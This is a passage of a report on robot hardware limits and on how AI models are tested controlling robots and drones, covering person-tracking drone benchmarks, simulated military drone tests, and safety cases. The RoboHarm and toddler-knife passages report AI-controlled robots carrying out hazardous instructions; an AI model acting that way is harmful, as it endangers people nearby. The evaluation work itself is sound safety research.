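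Production has been difficult too. In April 2026, Musk said that output would rise only as fast as "the least lucky, slowest, dumbest part" among some 10,000 unique items. The Information's *Tesla's Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* reports that by September, Tesla had raised production about tenfold in a few months but still had problems with the hands and with automated equipment. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) puts the rate at several hundred robots a week and reports that hands broke and suppliers couldn't keep up. The production line's eventual target is about 20,000 a week. These problems limit how many robots exist, not what one robot can do, so they provide little evidence about C(B, E).

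Optimus is limited by its AI as well as its hardware. Lambert also reports that the AI did not generalise well to new situations, and Musk listed it among the problems to solve before deliveries to other companies begin around the end of 2027. Tesla plans to address this by having 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy. If their hands lasted only a month, 10,000 robots practising continuously would use up 120,000 pairs a year, so Tesla may have to make the hands more durable before it can afford to train a better policy and see what the hands can do with it.

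## How AI models are tested on robots and drones

Robotics specialists developed the policies in the earlier cases, usually working on one machine at a time. A general-purpose AI model might do part of their job, either by writing the control software or by steering the robot directly. AI companies and outside testers have begun to measure how well current models do this. Most of their tests keep the robot and its surroundings the same and change the model.

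The *control interface* is the level at which the model commands the robot. At the lowest level, the model chooses a torque for every motor. At the highest, it sends an instruction such as "walk forward" to a policy that somebody else has trained. Let Π(M, I) be the set of policies that a model M can produce through an interface I. Apart from luck,

score in a test ≤ max over π in Π(M, I) of S(π, B, E) ≤ C(B, E)

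A model may score below the best it can do on a robot because the tester allowed too few attempts or wrote a poor prompt. The model's best can also fall short of what the robot is capable of, either because the model isn't good enough or because the interface rules out the best policies. A low score can therefore have several causes besides the hardware.

### Project Fetch

In August 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, asked eight of its researchers and engineers, none of them robotics experts, to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. According to Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), they were randomly split into two teams of four, and only one team had access to Claude. Both teams used the same off-the-shelf robot, Unitree's four-legged Go2. They first drove it with the manufacturer's controller. Then they had to connect their own computers to its camera and lidar (a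 laser sensor that measures distances), write a program to drive it, and make it find and fetch the ball by itself.

The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the team without Claude completed six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot. The team without Claude believed a false claim it had read online, gave up on the easiest way to connect and eventually needed a hint from the organisers. It wrote its driving program faster, but the program was harder to use. Neither team's robot fetched the ball autonomously. Nobody can separate the effect of Claude's help from differences between the teams, because there was only one team in each condition and they worked for only one day.

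Before that day, Anthropic had checked whether its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, could do the work alone. It got stuck on connecting to the robot. In the second phase of the project, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave most of the same tasks to Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first prompt and approved commands, but gave no other help. These are the times for the four tasks that both human teams had finished, with the total amount of code each wrote:

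| Who did the work | Time | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude, 2025 | 361 minutes | 1,136 |
| Team with Claude, 2025 | 181 minutes | 10,309 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone, 2026 | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 1,045 |

Opus 4.7 was fairly consistent over three trials, but it also failed to fetch the ball. It moved the robot behind the ball and knocked it towards the starting point without enough control to get it there. The hardware was capable of the task, since people had nudged the ball home with the handheld controller after some practice, and a researcher with more robotics experience than the original volunteers wrote a program that fetched it autonomously. Ilie and colleagues think Claude could very likely do the same with more time and better supporting software, but they don't report a run in which it did.

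The robot dog could already walk, so no task required the model to coordinate its legs. The project measured how quickly a model can start using unfamiliar hardware when the manufacturer has already solved the hardest control problem, as is usually the case for anyone who buys a commercial robot.

### One model, several control interfaces

In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models from five providers, mostly in simulation, on robot bodies including the Go2, Unitree's G1 humanoid and the Franka Panda arm. They kept each body's specification fixed and changed how the model was connected to the body.

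With *direct control*, the model itself is the policy. It reads the sensors and chooses every action. With *programmatic control*, it writes a Python program that does this. It can also train a policy by reinforcement learning, choosing the reward and the design of the network. Finally, it can give commands to a pretrained policy. The scores varied enormously:

| Body | Control interface | Result |
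|---|---|---|
| G1 humanoid, lying collapsed | Direct, Python program or self-trained policy | No model ever stood it up |
| Go2, standing | Python program | The best models balanced it for nearly two seconds, about the length of the test |
| Go2, navigating | Speed commands to a pretrained walking policy | Best model scored 54 out of 100 |
| Panda arm | Direct movements of the gripper | Success in 0% to 5.5% of trials |
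| Panda arm, ten of the tasks | The same, plus a pointing tool | Best model rose from 6% to 32% |

The humanoid's motors are very unlikely to have been too weak for it to get up, because Wei and colleagues ran the same type of robot, the G1, at 6 m/s. The failure may not show the limit of the AI models either. When they trained their own policies, they had four hours and, by default, at most 32 simulated robots at once, whereas Rudin and colleagues used thousands to train ANYmal to walk.

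The arm worked in simulated kitchens on tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. After each movement, the model received new images and force readings from the gripper, but no object coordinates. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had the best result, succeeding in 11 of 200 trials (5.5%). Newer models reached, touched and grasped objects more often than older ones, even when they didn't finish the task.

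The pointing tool is a small red cross on the gripper camera's image. The model can move the cross to get the identity and distance of the object under it. With this tool, Mythos Preview went from about 3 successes to 16 in 50 trials, and every other model also improved a lot. A full depth map, which also shows distances, made hardly any difference. On the walking robot, the most useful aid was a compass heading given as text.

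But these tools change more than the interface, because the cross returns an object's name and distance. A physical robot would need a depth sensor and object-recognition software to provide the same information. The Panda's payload, reach and accuracy stayed the same, but part of the improvement may have come from a better-equipped B in the capability formula.

Berman and colleagues also paired the models with MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model that proposes arm movements. The language model could accept, edit or replace each proposal. The models succeeded far more often this way than when they controlled the arm directly, but every pair did worse than MolmoAct alone on the standard benchmark's 40 tasks. Mythos Preview did worse there than two older Claude models because it overrode good proposals too often. On three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed by itself, only Mythos Preview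 had substantial success.

Berman and colleagues warn that anyone who tests a model by itself will underestimate what it can do as part of a complete robot system. A company that deploys a robot would normally give the model a competent walking or grasping policy, so the direct-control scores come from a set-up that few people would choose.

A higher-level interface is not always better. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, compared interfaces for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one two-armed robot. When Astra looked at the camera images and chose the movements itself, it succeeded in 90% of trials of a task that required selecting the right object. With a conventional control system, the figure was 30%. When Astra had to pick from a menu of ready-made movements using text descriptions instead of images, it succeeded in only 25% of trials, even though the test was easier. Presumably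 the menu lacked a movement the robot needed, or the text left out something visible in the images. The comparison covers only one set-up, and Toropov's employer, Toloka, sells data and evaluations to AI developers.

Supporting software can also make up for a low-level interface. The Decoder describes CaP-X, a study by Nvidia and others in which models wrote robot programs from building blocks at different levels of abstraction. The models did poorly without blocks that people had designed for the purpose. A system that generated several candidate programs and combined them closed much of this gap. Using only low-level blocks, it matched or beat human-written code on four of seven tasks.

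### Why the testers paused the simulator

The models are also too slow to control a legged robot directly. Berman and colleagues estimate that this takes about 83 commands a second, or one every 12 milliseconds. Without extended reasoning, the models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is 200 to 400 times too slow, so a robot that started to tip over would hit the floor long before the next command.

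In the balancing and standing tests, the researchers therefore paused the simulation, including gravity, until the model sent its next command. Without the pause, every model would have failed because it responded too slowly, and the test would not have measured differences in skill. The scores estimate what the models could do if they ran fast enough, and no one could reproduce them on a physical robot today. They are still lower bounds on what a fast version of the model could do with more attempts or better tools, because the pause only makes up for slowness.

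The Panda tests ran without pausing between commands. The arm is bolted to a table and stays where it is while it waits, so a slow model only makes the task take longer.

Besides using a faster model, developers can deal with the delay by having the model plan movements ahead while a program sends the commands. In a pilot study described in *VICTR* (2026), GPT-6 Astra wrote its own program to control a pair of real arms. The program sent the arms a new target 30 times a second and enforced safety stops, while Astra looked at the cameras and planned one to three seconds of movement at a time, much as ALOHA predicts movements in chunks. Planning ahead like this suits an arm better than a robot that is balancing. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that when someone had Astra control a walking four-legged robot directly at 50 commands a second, the attempt lasted only five seconds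 because the model was too slow.

### Drone-Bench and the value of splitting a task

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in realistic jobs, chose a task with more obvious potential for misuse. A small drone had to find a particular person in an office and follow them. Search and rescue teams need this ability, and so do people who want to spy on someone. Andon Labs turned the task into a benchmark called Drone-Bench and ran it without giving Anthropic access.

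The benchmark has five parts: reconstructing the office from video, locating the drone on the resulting map, navigating between rooms, detecting the person, and following them. The models write the software for each part, and Andon Labs scores it in simulation. Andon Labs compares it with software that its own staff, who were AI experts but not full-time roboticists, wrote with the help of coding agents. The staff's software also completed the whole task on a real drone, which showed that the hardware was sufficient for this office and that any failure by a model was due to its software.

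Andon Labs tested 15 models, from GPT-4o to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. By mid-2026 the best runs had reached the human-AI standard on every part except reconstruction, where the best reached about 47% of it. Fable 5 did best overall. On the real drone, it followed a person more closely than Andon Labs' own software did, but it couldn't get from one room to another. Errors in its map carried over into navigation, and it flew the drone into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

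A test of the complete task would have shown only that Fable 5 failed, as every earlier model presumably would have. Suppose a task has five independent stages, each with success probability p. The whole task succeeds with probability p⁵, which is 3% when p is 50%, 33% when p is 80% and 77% when p is 95%. The change is even more abrupt if one stage lags behind. If four stages succeed 95% of the time and the fifth never does, the whole task always fails, but improving the fifth to 95% raises the success rate from zero to 77%. Someone who scores each stage separately can anticipate this jump.

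The warning is reliable only if the benchmark tests the right stages. Anthropic and Andon Labs consider all five necessary, but the forest drone avoided trees without building a map, and the Czech racing team's drone flew from gate to gate without knowing the course. If a model could navigate an office without reconstruction, its weakness at that stage would matter less than the benchmark suggests.

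Another Andon Labs benchmark, described in Epoch AI's *Blueprint-Bench 2*, tests a similar skill in isolation. For each of 50 apartments, an AI agent examines about 20 interior photographs and draws a floor plan. A random plan scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1, so the score can show partial progress at this skill even when every complete drone mission fails.

Drone-Bench also compares a model's best run with its average run. Andon Labs ran each test ten times. Fable 5's best run reached the standard on four of the five parts, and its average run did so on three. Across the whole series of models, average performance trailed the best run by about six months. A gap is expected, because a model with a 7% chance of meeting the standard in any one run will meet it at least once in ten runs about half the time. Someone who can test ten programs in simulation and fly the best one will get something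 closer to the best run, but the average is the better guide for a drone that must work the first time in a new building.

The tests covered slow flight in one office with few people, and the published results stop at models from mid-2026.

DroneBench, a similarly named benchmark built by one aerospace engineer, Holder, instead tests models on four software engineering problems that arise in building a drone's control system. Each problem took Holder about an hour. The success rate of Claude models rose from 20% to 60% over three months, ending with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Holder describes this first version as in some sense the easiest possible one, because it involves no real hardware. He is more concerned about AI agents that could adapt such systems themselves than about AI helping inexperienced attackers, since a determined person could already acquire the knowledge and one drone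 can do only limited harm.

In both benchmarks, the models write software that then flies the drone. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* describes *DroneCATS*, which instead puts the model directly in the control loop and lists the permitted actions in its prompt. Small open models navigated well but often broke the rules for giving commands or failed to end the task properly. A score that counted only completed missions would not have shown that they could navigate.

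### Anthropic's conventional-weapons tests

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports tests of whether AI models can write flight software for military uses of drones. The tests took place entirely in simulation. Each model wrote code for the same kind of small drone and could revise that code after each of a fixed number of practice flights. All models faced the same sets of randomised conditions, so differences in score reflect the models rather than the drone or the weather.

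Claude Opus 5 did best overall, followed by Anthropic's two Mythos models. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, were well behind. The stronger models often succeeded in the easier settings, but no model reliably solved the hardest ones.

Anthropic treats these scores as a lower bound because the models had no internet access and no person to help them interpret the test flights, and a motivated user would have both. Anthropic thinks such help would fix many of the weaker models' mistakes.

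That reading applies only to the software. A real weapon might work less well than the simulated one, and Anthropic writes that nothing replaces testing on hardware. The test set-up included the drone, so the scores also don't measure whether someone could obtain or build a suitable machine. Anthropic expects access to materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important constraint for now, and calls for research into whether AI helps people overcome it.

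### GPT-6 Astra and its successors

Results on robots changed quickly after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that an OpenAI employee connected Astra to a robot arm and some paintbrushes the following week and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. Astra produced a good likeness after five attempts. The arm was an SO-101 worth about $150, according to Huxiu.

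Small errors that wouldn't spoil a painting can prevent a close fit. Huxiu also reports that Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 trials but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20.

*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) tested whether the improvement came from the model or from a better interface. Astra chose the arm's movements directly on RoboDojo, a manipulation benchmark, and the results confirmed the ability seen in the early demonstrations. Through the same interface, OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 succeeded 0.88% of the time and DeepSeek-Flash 1.92%. Testing that robot with GPT-5.5 in August would have given an evaluator good evidence about GPT-5.5 but very poor evidence about what the robot could do in September.

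The Chinese robot maker Galbot tested Astra on a wider range of bodies in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026). Astra was strongest at navigation, where it successfully followed written directions in 92% of trials. On its own, Astra had trouble coordinating the fingers of a robot hand. When it shared control with a learned policy, it succeeded in five of ten trials with such a hand and in 48% of a selection of RoboDojo tasks. On a humanoid with pretrained whole-body controllers, it beat the baseline methods on 13 of 30 tasks.

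By October, several groups had tested Astra with different interfaces and tasks. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) lists five such reports and points out that each covers only part of what the model can do.

Tests that run several models in the same framework are easier to interpret. Wallstreetcn's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated comparison in which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 76.28% and Astra 75.99%, a negligible difference. Both beat specialised robot policies at following instructions and understanding space, but all four language models lost to a specialised policy at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. The testers also removed parts of the supporting system. Without feedback on how far each movement had missed its target, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80% and the average time rose from 32.5 to 58.3 minutes.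 Without a record of its earlier actions, Astra solved two of four block-fitting layouts instead of all four. In the failures, it picked up the block but kept repeating the same failed placement.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested newer models on a simulated G1 with three-fingered hands and a head camera. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks, then ten scored attempts at each in new rooms, keeping only the notes and code it had written during practice. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100 and succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol 53.7.

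Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt. In July, no model could get a G1 off the floor, but the tasks and supporting software were different, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to better models. The models did much worse at household chores. In 90 attempts by all the models combined, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher, and no attempt ended with any laundry in the washing machine. The robot was the same throughout, so nobody could have predicted from its specification that it could add numbers on an abacus, which GPT-6.2 Astra did perfectly, but not load a shirt. Artificial Analysis did not report a test in which a person controlled the same robot to do the laundry, so it's unclear whether its hands were adequate for the task.

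*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with people at controlling a simple wheeled robot through the same interface. The robot had to do household delivery jobs such as passing the butter, and the people did better than the models.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many benchmarks into one index. In November 2026 general-purpose language models held the top two places, ahead of every policy built for robots. A 400-point lead on the index corresponds to ten-to-one odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark. The leader's odds against π0, an older robot policy, had doubled about every five months for two years, and about every five weeks since September.

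Playground suspects that AI companies have started to train their models specifically for robots. GPT-6.2 Astra rated 382 points higher than its coding ability would predict, equivalent to about nine times the odds. In June, Ilie and colleagues had written that Claude's progress with the robot dog did not come from any concerted effort to improve its robotics. The two accounts describe different models, so both may be right.

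On the hardest real-robot tasks that Playground tracks, the best language model succeeded only one time in ten. Each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost $115 in computing charges, most of it spent on failed attempts. A single attempt took about three minutes and cost about $11.50. At the same cost per attempt, a model that succeeded nine times in ten would cost about $13 per completed task. Playground estimates that the best system could reach that success rate within a year if the pace since September continues, though three months is a short basis for a one-year projection. Playground also sells evaluations, so it has an interest in drawing attention to the subject.

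Results on practical work are a useful check on such averages. Sina's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) reports on Robots' Last Exam, a benchmark released on 28 November with ten workplace scenes, including making milk tea, making coffee and working a till. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero on manipulation.

All these tests start with a robot and measure what a model can do with it. For a report on the state of robotics, Epoch AI instead chose a task and assessed whichever robot did it best, regardless of shape. This shows whether any existing robot can do the task, so a wheeled robot's success counts even if a humanoid does poorly.

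### What a robot does when it could cause harm

Other tests measure how a model behaves in dangerous situations. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes RoboHarm, a test in which three AI policies controlling real two-armed robots repeatedly received five hazardous instructions. They explicitly refused in only 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. This result measures only willingness, because a model that rarely refuses may still fail at the task.

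*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) compared how Claude models behaved in written scenarios and when controlling a simulated robot in the same situations. The models nearly always behaved safely in writing, but when controlling the robot, the small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so these are not real-world rates. They attribute many of the failures to models misunderstanding their surroundings. A weak model may thus be dangerous on a robot because of what it can't do, so a low score on a capability test wouldn't show that it is safe.

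## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares 14 hardware ceilings from the earlier cases. "Implicit" marks those that nobody stated outright.

| Claimed ceiling | Form | What removed it, or why it held | Did the hardware change? | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANYmal can't exceed 1.2 m/s | Track record, implicit | New policy trained in simulation | No | Policies worked for over three months |
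| Reliable walking takes a camera | Component | Undecided: a robot without one crossed rough ground, but not reliably | No | 70–80% on the hardest ground |
| Humanoids can't outrun people over a half-marathon | Track record, implicit | Better motors, cooling and testing, probably with better control | Yes, improved | One race, with a fall |
| Fast flight among trees takes a graphics processor | Component, implicit | One network replaced four stages of software | Yes, cheaper computer | 90% in simulation |
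| Champion-level drone racing takes external tracking | Component, implicit | Software located the drone from the gates | Yes, fewer sensors | Beat three former champions, but racing drones still crash often |
| Fine work takes an accurate arm | Component | Repeated correction by camera | Yes, cheaper arms | 20% to 96%, depending on the task |
| The da Vinci's joint readings are too poor for automation | Track record | Relative movements | Yes, cameras added | 8 of 8 gallbladders, outside the body |
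| Two fingers can't pick up a wide box lying flat | Physical, implicit | The robot tilted the box against a wall | No | 78% of trials |
| Moving an object within the hand takes nine motors | Component | Gravity, surfaces and arm motion | Yes, one motor | 15 of 30 long sequences |
| Dexterity takes touch sensors | Component | Undecided: touch helps most when the hand hides the object | Varies | In one comparison, 70% without touch and 89% with it |
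| Hovering takes a minimum power | Physical | Held: it follows from the laws of motion | No | No exceptions in still air, well above the ground |
| A robot at Baxter's price can't earn its place in a factory | Cost | Held for the software of 2012 to 2018 | No | Nobody has retested it with new software |
| Unsupervised driving takes a better computer than Tesla's Hardware 3 | Component | Held so far: its memory is too slow for Tesla's networks | No | Tesla gave up after seven years |
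| Humanoid hands can't work continuously | Component | Held so far: heat and wear | Yes, redesigned | Forearms were the commonest failure in 1,250 hours at a car plant |

Eight of these limits have been overturned, four have held and two are undecided. Only two of the eight, ANYmal's speed and the flat box, involved an unchanged machine. Another four involved machines with cheaper or fewer parts, which is good evidence that the original parts were unnecessary. The half-marathon is the weakest evidence for learning because the robots' hardware had also improved so much.

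### Why ceilings fell

Most of the arguments that failed relied on an unstated assumption about how the robot would do the task. For example, the claim that fine work requires an accurate arm assumes that the arm moves to a calculated position without visual feedback. Once ALOHA and the da Vinci could use cameras to correct their movements, they could do fine work without accurate arms.

A camera can sometimes replace a force sensor too. Benjie Holson, who proposed the humanoid household challenges mentioned earlier, gives an example from the company Physical Intelligence in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. The company's robots have no force sensing, but a camera on the wrist shows the rubber fingers and the object deforming. When a robot spreads peanut butter, the camera shows the knife bending and the bread squashing. The soft fingers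 may also reveal how hard the robot is gripping an egg, even though the egg itself looks the same under a gentle or hard grip.

Fast drones seemed to need a graphics processor because they ran a chain of computationally heavy steps, which one small learned policy replaced. But learning doesn't always reduce the computing a robot needs. Tesla's networks grew until they no longer fitted the computer that the company had sold as sufficient.

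In three cases, the surroundings did the job of a part the machine lacked. A wall held the box still, gravity moved an object within a simple hand, and rising air kept a glider up.

ANYmal, the forest drone and OpenAI's robot hand all use policies trained in simulation, though this training does not itself replace any hardware part.

Falling prices can remove a cost ceiling without any progress in control. In *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale* (2025), Brooks credits other industries for many of the cheap parts in robots. Small cameras and motion sensors came from smartphones, strong motors and high-capacity battery cells from electric scooters, and $3 processors that outperform the main processors of robots from 15 years earlier from smart appliances.

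### Which kinds of claim fell

All three track-record claims in the table fell, and so did four of the eight component claims. One of the two physical bounds fell and the other held. There are too few cases to establish how often each kind of claim falls.

In all the component claims that were overturned, the robot could get the same information or force from elsewhere. A camera could make up for inaccurate joints, and a racing drone could work out its position from the gates. But nothing else in a Tesla can substitute for faster memory, and nothing else in a robot hand can do the job of a worn-out gear. A smaller network needs less from the memory and a gentler grip puts less load on the gear, but so far neither reduction has been enough.

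Physical bounds should hold more often, almost by definition. The bound for the flat box failed because its assumption that the box would lie still was wrong, so arguments from physics need checking mainly for their assumptions about the task.

Track-record claims, such as that no robot of some type has ever done a task, are the easiest to refute. They are also the most likely to go unnoticed while they remain true, because there is usually no event to report.

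### The limits nobody writes about

The published cases are a biased sample, because researchers who try to overturn a limit and fail often publish nothing, and most limits that hold are never seriously tested.

Suppose people make 100 claims about what robots can't do, and 10 turn out to be false. Researchers report all 10 but only 5 of the 90 true ones. Someone who reads all 15 reports will see that two thirds of those claims were false, when the true rate is 10%.

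More generally, let f be the true fraction of claims that fall, and let k be how many times more likely a fallen claim is to be reported than one that held. Then

(fallen ÷ held, as reported) = k × f / (1 − f)

In the example, k is 18. The table above happens to have the same proportions, with eight hardware limits that fell and four that held. If k is also 18 for robotics, the true rate at which limits fall is 10%. If k is 3, the rate is 40%. Nobody has measured k, so the table can't show how often hardware limits fall.

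It is also unclear what counts as a claim. Five of the eight overturned limits were implicit, and after any success it is easy to think of a limit that it refutes.

News coverage has a similar bias. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, a Tiangong Ultra won the 100 m final in 8.64 seconds, 0.94 seconds faster than Usain Bolt's record, and ran 400 m in 38.15 seconds. Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt* (2026) lists these and other records. Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* (2026) also reports that the robots struggled with practical tasks such as hammering nails. Such failures are less likely to make headlines.

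Selecting cases in which a limit was overturned distorts any estimate of how likely the next claimed limit is to fall. It doesn't weaken the individual refutations. ANYmal ran at 1.5 m/s, however many other robots failed to get faster.

### Predictions made in advance

A list of limits written before the outcomes are known avoids much of this problem, because the limits that hold stay on the list. Brooks published such a list on 1 January 2018, covering self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review it every January until 2050. Most entries give a year before which something will not happen, and some also give a year by which it will. In 2025 he added five predictions about the decade to January 2036, including one about humanoids.

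The robotics entries stood as follows after his review of January 2026 and a further update that July:

| Prediction | Brooks's dates | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | Not before 2030, but by 2040 | Open |
| A robot can get around almost any US home | Laboratory demonstration not before 2026, expensive product not before 2030, affordable product not before 2035 | No demonstration that Brooks accepts |
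| A robot can give elderly people physical help with several tasks | Not before 2028 | Scored as correct 18 months early |
| A robot can carry a parcel from a vehicle to inside the front door | Demonstration not before 2025, deployment not before 2028 | No demonstration; deployment date scored as correct 18 months early |
| Humanoids' hands remain "pathetic" compared with human ones, and walking humanoids remain unsafe near people without new kinds of mechanism | Beyond 2036 for hands | Brooks stands by it |

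Brooks wrote in January that suction grippers had become much better at picking objects from jumbled piles, while hands with jointed fingers had improved very slowly. By July, he thought even his product dates for home robots were "in real danger", because nobody had shown the ability in a laboratory. He meant that the products would probably come later than those dates, which would not make a "not before" prediction wrong.

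All four robotics dates he has scored in these rows have held, but that is a small sample. If each had an independent even chance of failing, all four would still hold about one time in 16. The two delivery dates also aren't independent, since nobody can deploy a robot that can't yet do the task. The entries mix hardware with software, funding and demand, so a correct prediction doesn't show that hardware was the obstacle.

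Brooks scores his own predictions. In a Hacker News discussion of an earlier review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), one commenter complained that a prediction of no widespread flying cars before 2025 would still count as correct if they arrived in 2060. Another said a credible scorecard belonged on a third-party platform such as Metaculus. Several accused Brooks of unfairly changing his criteria for Waymo's robotaxis, which he doesn't regard as fully self-driving because people can assist them remotely. A defender replied that Brooks was responding to executives who were promising the same things much sooner, so his dates were bolder than they now look.

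Scoring the home robot prediction also required a judgement that its wording did not settle. The prediction was about a robot that could cope with a home's steps, clutter and narrow gaps. When Brooks found in January that nobody had demonstrated one, he excluded small four-legged robots because he considers them unsafe around children and able only to scramble about. Those are sensible requirements for a household product, but they weren't in the prediction. The word "pathetic" is even more open to interpretation, and Brooks expects that robot hands may improve markedly and still deserve it.

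The complaint that "not before" predictions are hard to get wrong matters less here, because a claim about a hardware ceiling is also wrong only if the thing it rules out happens. Brooks attached dates to such predictions and did well for eight years, at least by his own scoring.

### Fifteen tasks for humanoids

Holson's challenges are a second list made in advance, but the result was very different. He published 15 household tasks in September 2025 and expected the hardest to take a year or more. Scientific American reports that Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within months.

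Holson chose many of the tasks because he thought they required better hardware. In a comment quoted in *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, he wrote that he had expected spreading peanut butter and wiping glass to need force feedback, and using a key or turning a sock inside out to need a hand with many fingers. The robots did all of these with cameras and two-finger grippers, and he conceded that he had been wrong about all of them.

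*Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (Physical Intelligence, 2025) reports that the gripper couldn't do two of the hardest tasks. It was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and it couldn't peel an orange without a metal tool, which the rules forbade. *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (GMT8 Press, 2026) reports that by April 2026 a robot from the Chinese company Xingdong Era had peeled an orange with its hands alone. A different machine overcame this limit, whereas a better policy had overturned the claims about sensors and fingers.

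Physical Intelligence also trained a standard vision-language model for the same tasks, without the company's usual pretraining on robot data. That model never succeeded and on average got 9% of the way through a task, compared with 72% for the pretrained policy. A tester who had only the weaker model could easily have blamed the gripper for the failures.

Holson's list is not a fair sample of hardware limits either, because he tried to pick what robots would learn next. It differs from Brooks's list mainly in what counts as success. Holson's challenge required a video of a robot doing the task, whereas most of Brooks's dates are for products that people can buy and use.

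### One success and dependable work

Physical Intelligence's policies succeeded 52% of the time on average. Holson warned that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make them fail, and that each step towards more general ability seems to take about ten times as much data. To show how long reliability takes, he noted that Waymo's cars were driving on public roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. Brooks likewise writes in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that getting a technology to work at scale is "orders of magnitude harder" than getting it to work at first.

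*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), Epoch AI's report on the state of robotics, covered 14 tasks. Early in 2026, robots were in full commercial use for only two of them and in pilot use for another two. Robots could do three more fairly reliably in a laboratory, but not yet the remaining seven, which included cooking and cleaning a kitchen.

The successful tasks had controlled or forgiving conditions. One company's robots folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial customers in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. The best figure for harder laundry such as jeans was 75%. When a robot unlocked a door in one of Holson's tasks, it turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole. Rivière and Denain therefore suspected that it had trained on that lock.

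A business usually needs a long run of successes, because every failure costs it money or a customer. Some harms need only one. If a robot succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

while the chance of succeeding every time is pⁿ. With p at 52%, five attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success, but ten successes in a row would happen only about one time in 700. The same robot would be useless for a delivery company and good enough for a stalker who wants a single photograph through a window.

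This holds only if little is lost when an attempt fails, nobody notices the failure, and the attempts don't all fail for the same reason. A drone that crashes into a window on its first flight may not get a second flight. Harms that require many steps in a row, or many robots working together, need nearly as much reliability as commercial uses do. For accidents the relationship is reversed, because a robot that drops one cup in a hundred is more dangerous to people nearby than one that never drops any.

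## What a safety evaluation can infer from a machine's specification

An evaluator has to argue that serious harm is unlikely before clearing a robot for sale or an AI model for use on robots. Engineers in several industries do this with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the UK formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. AI researchers have more recently adapted them to AI models.

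*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible safety arguments into four kinds and illustrates them with a robber who might steal a diamond. One could argue that the diamond is safe because the robber is an infant (*inability*), in jail (*control*) or honest (*trustworthiness*), or because the head of the security service vouches for its safety (*deference*). The argument that a robot is safe because its hardware could not do the harm is an inability argument.

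### How an inability argument works

Clymer and colleagues start with a red team, a group of people who play the attacker. The team lists ways in which users or the AI system could cause the harm, then designs *proxy tasks*, which are safer tasks that the system could do if it were able to carry out anything on the list. If the system fails these tasks even after developers train it specifically to succeed, the developers conclude that it can't cause the harm. They also have to argue that the training brings out what the system can do, that the system won't acquire the ability later, and that the red team is about as resourceful as real attackers.

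For cyberattacks, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) breaks the overall safety claim into *risk models*, each of which names an actor, a way of doing harm and a target. In one example, a non-expert uses the AI to find flaws in critical infrastructure. The template derives proxy tasks from each risk model and tests from each task. It also states the assumption behind each step, for example that the test conditions resemble the real world, and lists *defeaters*, which are reasons a claim might fail despite the evidence.

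Both papers hold the AI model fixed and consider what it could do in any realistic setting, so their argument, if it succeeds, covers the model on every robot that users might connect it to. An argument from a specification holds the machine fixed and considers what any policy could do with it, so it covers the robot whichever model controls it. When one model fails a test on one robot, the result doesn't establish what that model could do on other robots or what other models could do with that robot.

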